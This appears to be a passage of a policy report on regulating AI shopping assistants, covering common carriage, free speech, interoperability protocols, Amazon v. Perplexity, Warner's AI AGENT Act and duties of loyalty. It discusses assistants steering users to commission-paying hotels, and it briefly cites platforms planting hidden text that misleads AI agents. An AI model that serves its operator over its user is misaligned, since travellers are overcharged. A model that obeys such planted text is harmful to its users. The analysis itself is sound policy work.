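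Both proposals protect companies that pay to build on a model. The hotel in Lyon buys nothing from the model provider, so neither proposal would help it. They would also weigh most heavily on Anthropic, which leads in sales of model access, rather than on OpenAI, which has the most popular assistant.

The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, addresses AI agents more directly. Its November 2026 report, *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, warns that they could concentrate market and political power in a few companies. In an article published in the institute's newsletter that January, *Amazon Seeks to Assert Control over Which AI Agents Can Shop Online*, FitzGerald (2026) argues that the law could oblige Amazon to admit every company's assistant on equal terms, as telephone companies had to connect their competitors. Under this proposal, a neutral body would set minimum security standards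 so that Amazon could not use safety as a pretext for keeping rivals out. FitzGerald adds that the same rules must ultimately apply to the companies that provide the assistants.

That last step reverses the direction of the duty, and it needs more explanation than FitzGerald gives it. For Amazon, equal access means letting every assistant use its shop. For an assistant, it could mean including every shop in the pool it chooses from, or ranking them all by the same criteria. FitzGerald's reasons for regulating assistants are personalised prices, targeted advertising and recommendations driven by commercial interests. A shop admitted on equal terms could still suffer from all three.

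### Earlier attempts to extend the doctrine online

Justice Clarence Thomas made the best-known modern argument for treating online companies as common carriers in his April 2021 concurrence in *Biden v. Knight First Amendment Institute*. The case began when President Trump blocked critics on Twitter, and it became moot after he left office. Thomas agreed that it was moot but wrote separately about the power of online platforms. He thought some of them resembled common carriers, or public accommodations such as inns, closely enough that legislatures might be able to limit their right to exclude people.

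Thomas argued that people's ability to go elsewhere matters only if the alternative is comparable, noting that travellers could always avoid a toll bridge by swimming across the river. By the same reasoning, if most travellers stop visiting hotel websites, the hotel's own site will be no substitute for appearing in an assistant's answers. However, no other justice joined the opinion, and it does not bind any court.

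Texas and Florida passed their social media laws the same year. Texas barred the largest platforms from removing or demoting posts because of the viewpoint they expressed. Florida barred large platforms from banning political candidates and required them to apply their own standards consistently. In the Texas case, the Fifth Circuit's lead opinion accepted that the platforms were common carriers. The Eleventh Circuit disagreed in the Florida case, reasoning that platforms had always required users to accept rules about what they could post, and that a state cannot take away a company's free speech rights by labeling it a common carrier. The Supreme Court reviewed both cases in *Moody v. NetChoice*. The majority did not resolve the disagreement, although Thomas wrote that lower courts should consider the common carrier doctrine.

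Ohio's suit against Google is the closest precedent for assistants because it concerned the choice and order of results. The state sued in June 2021, asking a court to declare Google Search a common carrier and a public utility so that Google could no longer favour its own products. According to MediaPost's *Google Defeats Ohio Suit Over Search Results*, Ohio argued that Google was open to all web users and earned advertising revenue by transporting information. In 2022, a judge dismissed the public utility claim but let the common carrier claim go ahead. The Ohio Attorney General's *AG Yost Gets First-Of-Its-Kind Court Decision in Google Lawsuit* (2022) presented the decision as the first of its kind.

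The state lost in August 2025. According to Jones Day (2025), the law firm that represented Google, the court found that Google Search did not transport people or property for hire and did not provide its results "indifferently", meaning to all alike. Ohio appealed, and a state appeals court ruled for Google on June 8, 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Google Beats Ohio’s Attempt to Strictly Regulate Search Function*, 2026).

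Goldman (2026), in *Google Search Isn’t a Common Carrier (duh)*, quotes the appeal ruling and enthusiastically agrees with it. The court distinguished the user's query, which reaches Google in the user's own words, from the results page, which Google creates by selecting, filtering and ranking information. A common carrier delivers other people's cargo largely as it received it, but Google creates the page it delivers, and the state's complaint was about that page.

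The court also saw no workable remedy. Judges in carrier cases traditionally ask whether a price is reasonable for the service, but users pay Google nothing for a search. A nondiscrimination order would therefore have to govern the content and ranking of the results. Google's size did not overcome these problems. The court accepted that the company's dominance raised legitimate concerns and suggested that they might justify narrow legislation on transparency or proven harms, but it would not create duties that the legislature had chosen not to enact.

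### Is an assistant a carrier?

The case for common carrier duties depends on whether the operator would owe them to users or to services, because an assistant meets the traditional tests much more easily for users.

The leading assistants are consumer products that anyone can use on standard terms, so they meet the holding-out test for users. Terms that exclude abusive users need not change this, since steamboat owners were common carriers and could still refuse passengers who caused disturbances.

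For services, the same test depends on how the operator admits them. An operator that publishes its conditions and accepts every app that satisfies them is holding itself out to app makers. One that negotiates a separate contract with each travel company resembles a haulier who picks his customers. When the assistant finds a hotel by searching the web, the operator has offered the hotel nothing. An operator could also escape the test by reserving the right to refuse anyone, as Amazon does with assistants that want to use its shop.

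Assistants already affect commerce widely enough to meet the public-interest test, but so do supermarkets, and since *Nebbia* meeting it has settled little.

Assistants do not yet meet the market-power test for users, because several capable assistants compete for them and most websites still accept visitors directly. For services, the test depends on how many of their customers rely on a single assistant and how many purchases those customers complete through it. Assistants still bring in such a small share of French shopping sites' traffic that few of those sites could meet the test yet. Forecasts suggest this will change. Sine cites a Bain & Company estimate that AI agents could account for hundreds of billions of dollars of American online shopping by 2030, though the estimate includes purchases that an agent only influenced.

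Assistants fail the test based on government franchises because no state has given an operator a legal monopoly on assistants or the power to take private land to run one. Ray regards such franchises as the real source of the duties of companies like gas suppliers.

The Ohio courts also required a common carrier to actually carry something. An assistant doesn't do this when it recommends hotels, and it probably falls further short than Google Search, because it writes the recommendation as well as choosing what goes into it. It comes closer when it carries out an order. If the user asks for two nights at a named hotel, the assistant passes the user's instruction, details and payment to a business the user chose. This resembles the outgoing query in the Ohio case, and the appeals court was willing to assume, for the sake of argument, that Google might owe some duty to pass a query on faithfully.

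A duty to carry out orders for any service the user names would therefore be much closer to common carriage than a duty to rank services fairly. The first duty would stop Google, for instance, from having Gemini refuse to book through a travel site that competes with Google's own hotel search. It would not help hotels the user has never heard of, which depend most on the assistant's shortlist.

Payment could strengthen the claim further. Ray's point that carriers owe equal treatment to customers but not to suppliers counts against the hotel as long as it pays the operator nothing. If the operator starts charging hotels a commission on each booking, as Colville fears, they become its customers. A court or regulator would also have a rate to examine, which the Ohio court found missing from free search. Both changes would make it easier to treat the operator as a carrier.

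A duty to treat users equally is easier to justify in law than a duty to sellers, but it is less urgent for now because operators compete for users and seldom want to turn them away. It could still matter if operators began to vary their fees according to what they knew about each person. The old railway rule against charging customers different prices for a like service would apply to those fees, but not to the prices that hotels set. Sellers have more to fear from an assistant than users do, yet the common law offers them less protection, so they would need a statute.

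### Is there a body of common carriage law to apply?

Reid's critique of the doctrine also applies to a statute, because calling a company a common carrier does not settle which rules should bind it. Under a law that only declared assistants to be common carriers, a hotel could not tell whether it had a right to admission, a fair ranking or a regulated commission. A court would have to invent the answer, which the Ohio judges declined to do.

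Advocates can reply that they do not need the common carrier label. Narechania and Sitaraman treat the law of networks, platforms and utilities as a set of tools a legislature can choose from. Ramzanali and Rajan specify the conduct they want to forbid and the customers they want to protect. Proposals drafted this way avoid Reid's objection because they do not depend on whether an AI company resembles a traditional common carrier, such as a ferry.

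Once advocates give up the label, though, they can learn from the long history of common carriage but can no longer treat it as an argument in itself. They have to show that each duty suits assistants, and they cannot assume that a company subject to one of a carrier's duties should bear the rest. They also lose an easier answer to the companies' free speech claims, which is what Texas and Florida most wanted from the label.

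### The free speech objection

The US First Amendment restricts laws that interfere with speech, and the Supreme Court applies it to companies as well as individuals. The majority in *Moody* explained that a platform engages in expression when it compiles other people's posts into a feed according to its own standards, and that a state may not change the mix to achieve what the state considers a better balance of views. The Ohio appeals court relied on *Moody* when it described Google's search results as the company's own expressive product and warned that carrier status would trigger First Amendment review rather than avoid it.

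An assistant's shortlist appears to be an even clearer case of speech, because the assistant selects a few hotels from many, as an editor might, and also writes the recommendations. But it is harder to say whose speech this is. *Moody* expressly left open how the law should treat feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no standards of the platform's own. An assistant that looked for the cheapest room near the venue because the user had asked for it might be similar to such a feed. An operator that instructed its model to favour hotels with good labour practices would have a stronger claim to be expressing a view.

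Justice Barrett raised a related problem in her separate opinion in *Moody*. She imagined a platform that tells an AI system to remove "hateful" posts and leaves it to decide which posts those are. She was unsure whether a human being with First Amendment rights would then have made the expressive choice. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on California's restrictions on personalised feeds for children. It concluded that whether such a feed is expressive depends on how each platform's algorithm works. Courts may likewise need evidence about how an operator trains and instructs its assistant.

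In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI, a service that offers conversations with fictional characters, after her fourteen-year-old son died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, said she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech, and she let most of the case continue. She allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech, which may be the stronger argument because it does not require a court to decide whether a model can be a speaker. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

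The Florida and Ohio decisions support different conclusions, but they do not contradict each other. In Florida, Conway made a preliminary decision about conversation that no person had written or selected, while the Ohio court had a full record of how Google chose and arranged its results. An assistant's recommendation shares features with both the conversation in the Florida case and the search results in the Ohio case.

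Limiting the duties to commerce would help them survive a First Amendment challenge, because the Supreme Court has allowed many rules on business conduct that affect speech incidentally. In *Lorain Journal v. United States* (1951), the dominant newspaper in an Ohio town refused advertisements from merchants who also advertised on a local radio station. The Court upheld an order against this practice, even though the order limited the newspaper's control over what it printed. Similarly, a law could probably forbid an assistant's operator from punishing hotels that also deal with a rival assistant. In *Pittsburgh Press* (1973), the Court let a city forbid newspapers from sorting job advertisements into columns for men and women, because the sorting assisted illegal discrimination in hiring.

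A rule limited to commerce would protect sellers most in admission and payment, and least in the assistant's shortlist, where the operator has the most discretion. A duty to accept any qualified hotel's booking system, complete users' orders and charge equal commissions concerns the operator's dealings with businesses, and the operator could still say whatever it liked about each hotel. A duty to recommend hotels evenly would be harder to defend, because a state could not order a restaurant critic to treat all restaurants alike, and an independent opinion is ordinary protected speech even when it is about a commercial product.

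Advocates have a possible precedent for going further. In the 1990s Congress required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations, which depended on cable to reach many homes. The Supreme Court accepted that the rule affected the cable companies' speech but upheld it by five votes to four in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1997), because it served important economic aims unrelated to what the stations said. In *Moody*, the Court also named the enforcement of competition law as a legitimate way to protect the public's access to many sources of information. A legislature relying on *Turner* would need evidence that assistants control sellers' access to customers. Requiring a cable system with dozens of channels to add a station is also a smaller intrusion than requiring an assistant to include a particular hotel in a list of three.

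Recommendations that a hotel has paid for are easier to regulate. Courts give advertising less protection than other speech, and none if it is misleading, so a law could require an assistant to tell users when a commission has influenced its choice. Disclosure is also central to the "assistant neutrality" that Srinivasan (2026) proposes. Assistants would identify and link to their sources, and users could easily change which assistant their phone's button or wake word activates. Rival assistants could buy access to search indexes and important datasets on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory (FRAND) terms. An independent overseer would publish figures on compliance. Srinivasan deliberately omits any rule on ranking, which greatly reduces the constitutional risk, but an operator could disclose its sources and still leave the same hotels off every list.

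A complete win on the free speech argument could expose operators to more liability. Section 230, a federal law of 1996, shields online companies from most liability for information that other people provide, but not for their own speech. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit relied on *Moody* to hold that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression and so fell outside that shield. An operator that calls its shortlist protected speech would find it harder to deny responsibility when a recommendation causes harm.

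The objection has much less force outside the United States. The DMA already forbids gatekeepers to favour their own products when ranking results on their designated services. The EU's courts have also upheld a finding that Google broke competition law by favouring its own shopping service over rival comparison sites in search results. The EU could extend the same rule to assistants without deciding whether a model's answer is speech. Ramzanali and Wheeler think the DMA's rules suit the abuses they expect from AI companies, but they reported in May 2026 that the Commission had recently decided against extending the law to generative AI services.

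## The case for interoperability duties

If the law forbids Google from favouring its own hotel search, a regulator has to decide what a fair ranking would have looked like. Supporters of interoperability want to avoid this by having the law open the connections between assistants and services, and between one assistant and another. A user who distrusted Gemini's shortlist could then give the same task to Claude without anyone having to prove that Gemini was biased.

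### Why open connections instead of policing rankings

Regulators can more easily test whether a connection is open than whether a recommendation is fair. If a travel site must accept bookings from any qualified assistant, an inspector can send one test booking through a small company's assistant and another through the site's own, then compare the results. No such test exists for a shortlist, because sensible people disagree about which three hotels in Lyon best suit a conference guest. Through *Carterfone* and number portability, the FCC similarly made it easier to change telephones and telephone companies without judging which were good.

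Opening a connection also raises fewer free speech problems than regulating a shortlist, since it leaves the operator's recommendations alone.

However, easy switching does not help a traveller who overpays for a room and never finds out. The best reply is that open connections would also let people use assistants together. A second assistant that could see the first one's shortlist and query the same travel sites could repeat the search and report any cheaper room. Few people would check every booking by hand, but software could do so easily. An operator that steered users towards overpriced rooms would risk exposure even if only some of them checked. The check would be less reliable if the second assistant's operator took commissions from the same hotels.

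Requiring shops, airlines and messaging services to open to every assistant would help small assistants but make ChatGPT harder to leave. To stop any assistant from becoming unavoidable, the law would also have to make the largest operators open their own products to rivals.

### How an assistant reaches a service

An assistant can use a hotel's booking page without anyone's help by working the screen as a person would. It takes a picture of the page, and the model finds the date fields and the booking button. The software types or clicks, then takes another picture to check the result. This works on almost any site, but it is slow, and a redesigned page can cause the model to make mistakes. The hotel may not be able to tell the assistant from a human visitor. If the user has logged in, the assistant can usually do anything the account allows, including cancelling other bookings.

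A published interface, or API, is more reliable. The assistant sends the dates and number of guests in a fixed format and receives rooms and prices as data. The hotel can issue a credential that lets the assistant make a booking but not change a password. The hotel can also withdraw the interface or charge more for it. In 2023 Reddit, a discussion site, began charging for its API. The developer of Apollo, a popular app for reading Reddit, calculated that he would owe about $20 million a year, and closed the app.

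Separate interfaces also create more work for developers. If ten assistants each need a separate adapter for each of a thousand services, developers have to write 10,000 adapters. If everyone follows a shared protocol, each company adapts its own product once, for a total of 1,010 adapters.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, connects assistants to services and data. A travel company, for example, runs a program called a server, which lists the actions it offers, such as "search rooms", and the information each one needs. The assistant reads the list, the model picks an action, and the server carries it out and returns the result. In December 2025 Anthropic handed MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic set up the new body with OpenAI and the payments company Block, and early backers included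 Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. The transfer makes it harder for one company to change the protocol to favour its own assistant, although large companies still have the most influence.

Agent2Agent connects one AI agent to another. Each agent publishes a "card" describing what it can do, and other agents can then send it tasks and follow their progress without seeing how it works inside. A general assistant could use the protocol to hand the Lyon booking to an agent that specializes in travel. Google announced Agent2Agent in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June.

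Two rival protocols cover shopping. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in September 2025. It lets an assistant open a checkout with a merchant, change the order and pass on a payment credential limited to that purchase. The merchant remains the seller and can refuse the order. Google published the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), developed with Shopify, Walmart, Target and other retail companies, in January 2026. UCP covers more of the process, from finding out what a merchant's systems support to handling an order after the sale, and it can run over MCP and Agent2Agent.

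Anyone may use either commerce protocol, but both began under the control of the companies that wrote them, not a neutral body. Walmart can afford to support both, but a family hotel depends on whichever ones its booking software supports, so it could be easy to book through one assistant and hard to book through another.

None of the four protocols requires anyone to connect. OpenAI built ChatGPT's apps on MCP, but a travel company with a working MCP server still needs OpenAI's approval to appear in ChatGPT's app directory. Similarly, the standard telephone socket was no use to AT&T's rivals without a rule that let customers plug the rivals' equipment into it.

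### Could technology make a duty unnecessary?

Marro and Torr (2025) argue in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* that AI is removing the main obstacles to interoperability. Open interfaces have been expensive to build, and a market leader has little reason to pay for something that helps its customers leave. But agents built on large language models can translate between data formats and use screens designed for people, so two services can exchange data even if neither has prepared for it. Marro and Torr call this "universal interoperability" and expect it to be very cheap and practically unavoidable. They also expect new security risks and a build-up of improvised connections that are hard to maintain.

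A legal duty would matter much less if assistants can work from the web pages that shops show to people, since a shop that wants human customers has to keep showing them those pages.

*Superplatforms are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* (Lin et al., 2025) explains why a platform might resist AI assistants. Superplatforms gather many services into one ecosystem and make money from users' attention, largely through advertising. An assistant that fetches a product doesn't look at the advertisements around it. It may also become the place where users start, which would make the platform one supplier among many. Lin and colleagues conclude that platforms will have to constrain agents or even attack them, and survey the techniques available. They stress that they are predicting such attacks, not recommending them.

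Amazon earned about $56 billion from advertising in 2024, so it has a strong incentive to obstruct assistants. It could block automated visitors, repeatedly demand proof that a visitor is human, or fill its pages with text that misleads models but is invisible to people. Each of these would make it more expensive to connect an assistant to the site, which Marro and Torr expect to be cheap. Large operators could keep up with the countermeasures more easily than startups could, so without regulation, only the biggest assistants might have reliable access.

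Both papers make arguments about the future, and neither measures how often platforms succeed in keeping agents out. They disagree less than their titles suggest, since one is about the cost of building connections and the other is about who would want to break them. Lin and colleagues add that agents could become the next gatekeepers, so a defeat for a platform may not be a gain for users.

When a user and a shop disagree about whether an assistant may access the shop, someone has to decide between them. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* calls for new shared rules for such decisions and institutions to uphold them. For shopping, the rules would have to settle at least whether an assistant must identify itself, when a shop may refuse it, and who pays for its mistakes. American law has so far answered few of these questions.

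### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's own account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the Amazon store. Perplexity went ahead anyway, and declined to identify the assistant in the short text a browser sends to name its software. Doing so would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

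Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, a federal district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that Amazon had not authorised Perplexity to access its site and that Amazon customers' permission made no difference. On that view, a shop could keep out any assistant by telling the assistant's operator to stay away.

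The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on August 4. It first considered whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all. When a customer asks for a product, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser window on the customer's machine and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Only the customer's browser communicates with Amazon.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges read "whoever" to mean a person and held that Perplexity's assistant was a tool, so the customer, not Perplexity, had used it to access Amazon's computers. The claim under the California law failed for the same reason.

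Two earlier cases helped the court draw this line. In *Power Ventures*, a company was liable after its own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook. In *BrandTotal*, a company was not liable for a browser extension that only collected data Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. Comet's assistant did more than the extension, but Perplexity's servers likewise never contacted the site directly, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) points out.

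The CFAA is also a criminal law, and courts resolve doubts about such laws in favour of the accused. The judges worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary people criminals for shopping with an assistant. They were unimpressed by Amazon's evidence of harm, which included the possibility that the assistant would miss the best price or product, and unconvinced by Amazon's security concerns.

On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case and called the assistant "uniquely reckless", according to FindLaw. The court refused on September 10. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes Judge Milan Smith's August opinion, in which he warned that an injunction would "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

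The Ninth Circuit's ruling is narrow. The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges assessed only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far, and the case has gone back to the district court. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that the judges did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon had suffered the $5,000 loss that the CFAA requires.

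The ruling also depends on how Perplexity built its product. An operator that controls its assistant more closely, or whose own servers contact the shop, might still be liable. At its launch in 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent worked in a browser on OpenAI's computers, an arrangement the ruling protects much less clearly. The ruling thus gives operators a legal reason to work through the user's screen, even where a direct connection would be faster and easier for the shop to monitor.

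The court said in a footnote that its ruling also left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. But IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* notes that Amazon's terms on agents apply to the customers who use them, not to companies such as Perplexity. Amazon might therefore have to suspend or sue its own shoppers, which would be unpopular.

Operators may also be vulnerable to other claims. The data company hiQ won an important CFAA ruling against LinkedIn in 2022 over its automated copying of public profiles. But the district court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ. In comments published with McCarthy's analysis, Eric Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won against a company whose software helped brokers buy scarce tickets.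 He suggests that courts may look closely at how much an operator helps its users, and that it remains unclear when a toolmaker becomes a participant.

The larger gap for supporters of interoperability is that Perplexity's win gave it no right to connect to Amazon. The court held only that Perplexity was unlikely to have broken two anti-hacking laws. Amazon doesn't have to build an interface for assistants, keep its pages readable to them or stop trying to detect them. It is also free to give Alexa+ better access than any rival has. After *Trinko*, a right to connect would almost certainly need a new statute.

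### From the ACCESS Act to the AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has been proposing an interoperability statute since 2019, when he introduced the ACCESS Act to open up large social networks. The Congressional Research Service's *The Big Tech Antitrust Bills* (2021) describes a House version as an attempt to reduce network effects and switching costs, which protect established companies. The bill would have let users move their data to a competitor and let competitors connect to the large network.

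The latest version of the ACCESS Act, from May 2025, would cover communications platforms with more than 100 million monthly users. It would also let people appoint an outside company to manage their accounts, according to BillTrack50's *ACCESS Act of 2025*. Congress has not passed any version, despite support from both parties. Republicans Lindsey Graham and Josh Hawley were among the sponsors in 2023.

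Warner extended the idea of an appointed manager to AI in the AI AGENT Act, which he released as a discussion draft on June 29, 2026. He introduced it as S. 5051 on July 21, without co-sponsors, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the bill as pending there and says it keeps the draft's main parts: a right to appoint an agent, a duty on platforms to admit that agent, duties the agent owes its user, and a register kept by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

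### What platforms would have to do

The June draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would place its duties on "large online platforms", defined as consumer products or services with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any month of the past year. Users of these platforms could appoint one or more "custodial user agents" to shop, manage accounts and settings, and handle their posts and other online interactions. They could withdraw this authority at any time.

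The platform would have to maintain an interface that let appointed agents act "on the same terms as a user". An agent would get no more access than the user has. If the platform connected its own agent, it would have to offer competing agents a functionally equivalent connection. Amazon, for example, could not give Alexa+ a fast, complete interface and leave Perplexity's assistant to read the screen. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 set a similar standard for local telephone companies.

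A platform would have to give agents access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. It could set reasonable limits on how often and how heavily agents used the interface, and charge those that exceeded them. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* gives the example of an agent that checks a product's price thousands of times an hour. The platform would have to publish its limits and fees and keep them reasonably proportionate to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access. An agent's provider could ask the FTC to review the limits and fees.

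That standard is open to interpretation. Amazon could argue that an assistant with access to a customer's stored cards creates a high risk and justifies a high fee, and the draft has no formula for pricing that risk. Even the FCC's detailed formula for telephone rents did not prevent years of litigation.

A platform would also set privacy and security standards, limited to what is reasonably necessary to address a threat, and file them with the FTC for publication. If it refused an agent under those standards, it would have to report its reasons to the FTC and tell the provider what was wrong. The provider would then have a set period, provisionally 14 days in the draft, to fix the problem. The platform could keep the agent out until the provider demonstrated the fix.

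The provider could also appeal to the FTC, which could restore access if the refusal was arbitrary or the platform's information did not support it. This test is lenient on the platform, because a reasonable refusal would stand even if the FTC would have decided differently. The draft also sets no deadline for the FTC to decide an appeal, so a startup shut out of Amazon for six months might go out of business before it wins.

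A platform could refuse agents whose providers had not registered, that repeatedly assisted fraud, or whose users had withdrawn consent. It could not change its interface or terms if the purpose or a substantial effect was to undermine access unreasonably.

Goodman expects enforcement to be difficult because the EU has struggled to enforce its interoperability rules against Apple and Meta. The draft's timetable could make it harder. Platforms would have to publish their interface documentation within 120 days of enactment, but the government's standards agency, NIST, would have 180 days to identify or write the common protocols. Each platform might therefore document its own design before NIST had settled on a common standard.

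### What agents would have to do

An agent's provider would have to register with the FTC before using these interfaces, and so would people who run an agent only for themselves. The FTC could accept the provider's own statement of compliance, and the agency or an approved certification body would then have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft does not clearly say whether the agent could connect in the meantime. If it could, startups would be able to connect quickly, but a careless or dishonest provider might have access to users' accounts for six months before anyone checked.

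A certification body could not get most of its income from any single platform or agent provider. An agent with a valid certificate would be presumed to comply, but the FTC could rebut that presumption with evidence. The FTC could remove a provider from the register if the provider or its agent broke its duties.

The agent would have to protect the user's data and collect only what its tasks required. It could not sell the data or use it for advertising or profiling. It would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. It could not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause foreseeable harm, or go against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It could hand work to another company's agent only with the user's specific permission. No contract or consent form could waive these duties.

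Operators could still earn money under the rules. Warner's office suggests user fees, advertising that doesn't rely on tracking, and possibly commissions on sales, provided the agent never puts its own interests above the user's. A hotel could pay the operator a commission on a booking, but the operator could not use the commission to decide which hotel to show the traveller first.

To make breaches visible, the assistant would have to keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request. For the Lyon booking, a record could list the sites the assistant searched, the rooms it found and the one it booked. Establishing why it chose that room would be harder. Goodman points out that a model's account of its own reasoning is not yet reliable evidence, and that an honest misjudgement of what a user wants may look the same as self-preferencing.

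The FTC would enforce the scheme and count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines. Users, platforms and agents could complain to the agency, but the draft gives them no new right to sue. It also leaves open who pays when an authorised agent makes a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. The draft refers problems of fraud, misuse and error to a working group of federal agencies.

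The firm also notes that the bill gives agents a separate access route and does not cover assistants that control the user's browser, as Comet's does. An operator might stay outside the scheme to avoid its duties and rely on the Ninth Circuit's ruling for protection from hacking claims, though the platform could still try to block its assistant. Congress would have to close this gap or make the official route so much better that few operators would want to use another.

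### Would ChatGPT count as a platform?

The June draft would very probably cover ChatGPT. Its definition of an online provider includes companies that offer consumers "artificial intelligence services", so the only other requirement is size. ChatGPT would meet that requirement if just one in twenty of its monthly users worldwide were in the United States.

The draft does not define "customers or subscribers", so OpenAI could argue that the terms exclude people who use the free version. But that reading would also exempt most social networks, whose users generally pay nothing, even though the draft names social media among the services it covers. FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* likewise describes the threshold as 50 million users and includes AI services. Gemini would probably qualify too, while Claude would qualify only if at least about a fifth of its users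 were American.

OpenAI would then have duties in two roles. When ChatGPT shopped on Amazon through the new interface, it would be an agent with duties to its user. When a user appointed Claude to work inside their ChatGPT account, ChatGPT would be the platform and would have to let Claude in. Claude could, for example, read the user's past conversations about a trip to Lyon and continue planning it, though it could see no more than the user can. Few proposals go as far in requiring a leading assistant to open itself to rivals.

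The hotel would not gain a right to appear in ChatGPT's answers, because the draft gives access rights to users and their agents, not to sellers. It also would not have to admit any assistant to its own website, since it is far below the threshold. If ChatGPT passed it over for a worse hotel that paid a commission, only the traveller would have been wronged under the draft.

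## The case for a duty of loyalty to the user

Warner's draft bill protects the traveller but not the overlooked hotel, and supporters of a duty of loyalty think this is right. People want an assistant to discriminate between hotels for them by price, noise, distance and anything else they care about. An assistant that gave every hotel in Lyon an equal chance would be of little use to a conference guest. On this view, the law should make sure the assistant chooses for the guest's reasons rather than its operator's.

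### What human agents owe

Under the law of agency, a person who acts for someone else, such as an estate agent, broker or lawyer, is the agent, and the person they act for is the principal. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, defines agency as a fiduciary relationship in which both sides agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and "subject to the principal's control".

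*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, sets out the main duties an agent owes a principal. A loyal agent acts only for the principal, and may serve two principals with opposing interests only if both give informed consent. The agent may not take secret commissions or use the principal's information for other purposes, and must tell the principal about facts that matter to the job. The duty of care requires the competence and diligence that agents normally show in similar circumstances. The duty of obedience requires the agent to stay within its authority and follow lawful instructions.

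A travel agent who books a noisy hotel because it pays him a 15% commission is disloyal, while one who books it because he didn't read the reviews is careless. A disloyal agent may have to give up the profit as well as compensate the client. An agent can also breach the duty of loyalty without harming the client. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) gives the example of a lawyer who trades shares using a client's information, which is a breach even if the client loses nothing. This matters for small, hidden losses, such as a traveller overpaying by €10, because a court can look at what the agent gained.

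In the mid-2010s the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed similar duties for technology companies. He argued that these companies collect and use so much personal data that they should be treated as "information fiduciaries", with duties to their users like those of a financial adviser. In 2016 he and the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain suggested that companies might accept such duties in exchange for relief from differing state laws.

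Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company's directors already owe duties to shareholders, who profit from the practices a duty to users would restrict. Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that companies in healthcare and finance already owe duties to patients and clients that sometimes override those to shareholders. That reply is more convincing for an operator that earns its money from subscriptions than for one that earns it from advertising. Cheong and colleagues also object that platforms serve many users with conflicting interests and seldom receive a specific task from any of them. The point about tasks applies less to assistants, since "book me a hotel" is a specific task from a particular person.

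*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies agency law and the economics of delegation to AI agents. It identifies four problems: the agent may have information the user lacks, the limits of its authority may be unclear, its loyalty may be divided, and it may pass work to other agents. In Kolt's example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction does not specify which methods are off limits or when the agent should check with the user.

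People usually manage human agents by rewarding good results, monitoring their work and penalising breaches. Kolt doubts that these methods will be enough for AI agents, which quickly make large numbers of decisions that are hard to interpret. He therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make AI agents' conduct visible and settle who is liable for it.

### What the advocates propose

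The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, a June 2026 report by Sally Hubbard, says policymakers can either require AI agents to represent their users or let them serve the companies that deploy them. In one example, an agent buys an airline ticket. The operator could charge the traveller more and take a cut, and might know better than the airline how much the traveller would pay.

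Hubbard would apply ordinary fiduciary duties to AI agents that do the work of human agents. She also wants audits, interoperability, protection from surveillance, and limits on dominant companies' use of infrastructure and distribution to exclude rivals. She therefore treats loyalty as a supplement to competition rules.

The institute also offers the weaker option of making sure users understand when an agent works for a company instead of for them. Genasci Smith and colleagues think disclosure is useful but not enough, because it helps only people who have the time and skill to evaluate it and an alternative to switch to. A traveller who reads that the operator "may earn a commission" still can't see which hotels the assistant left out.

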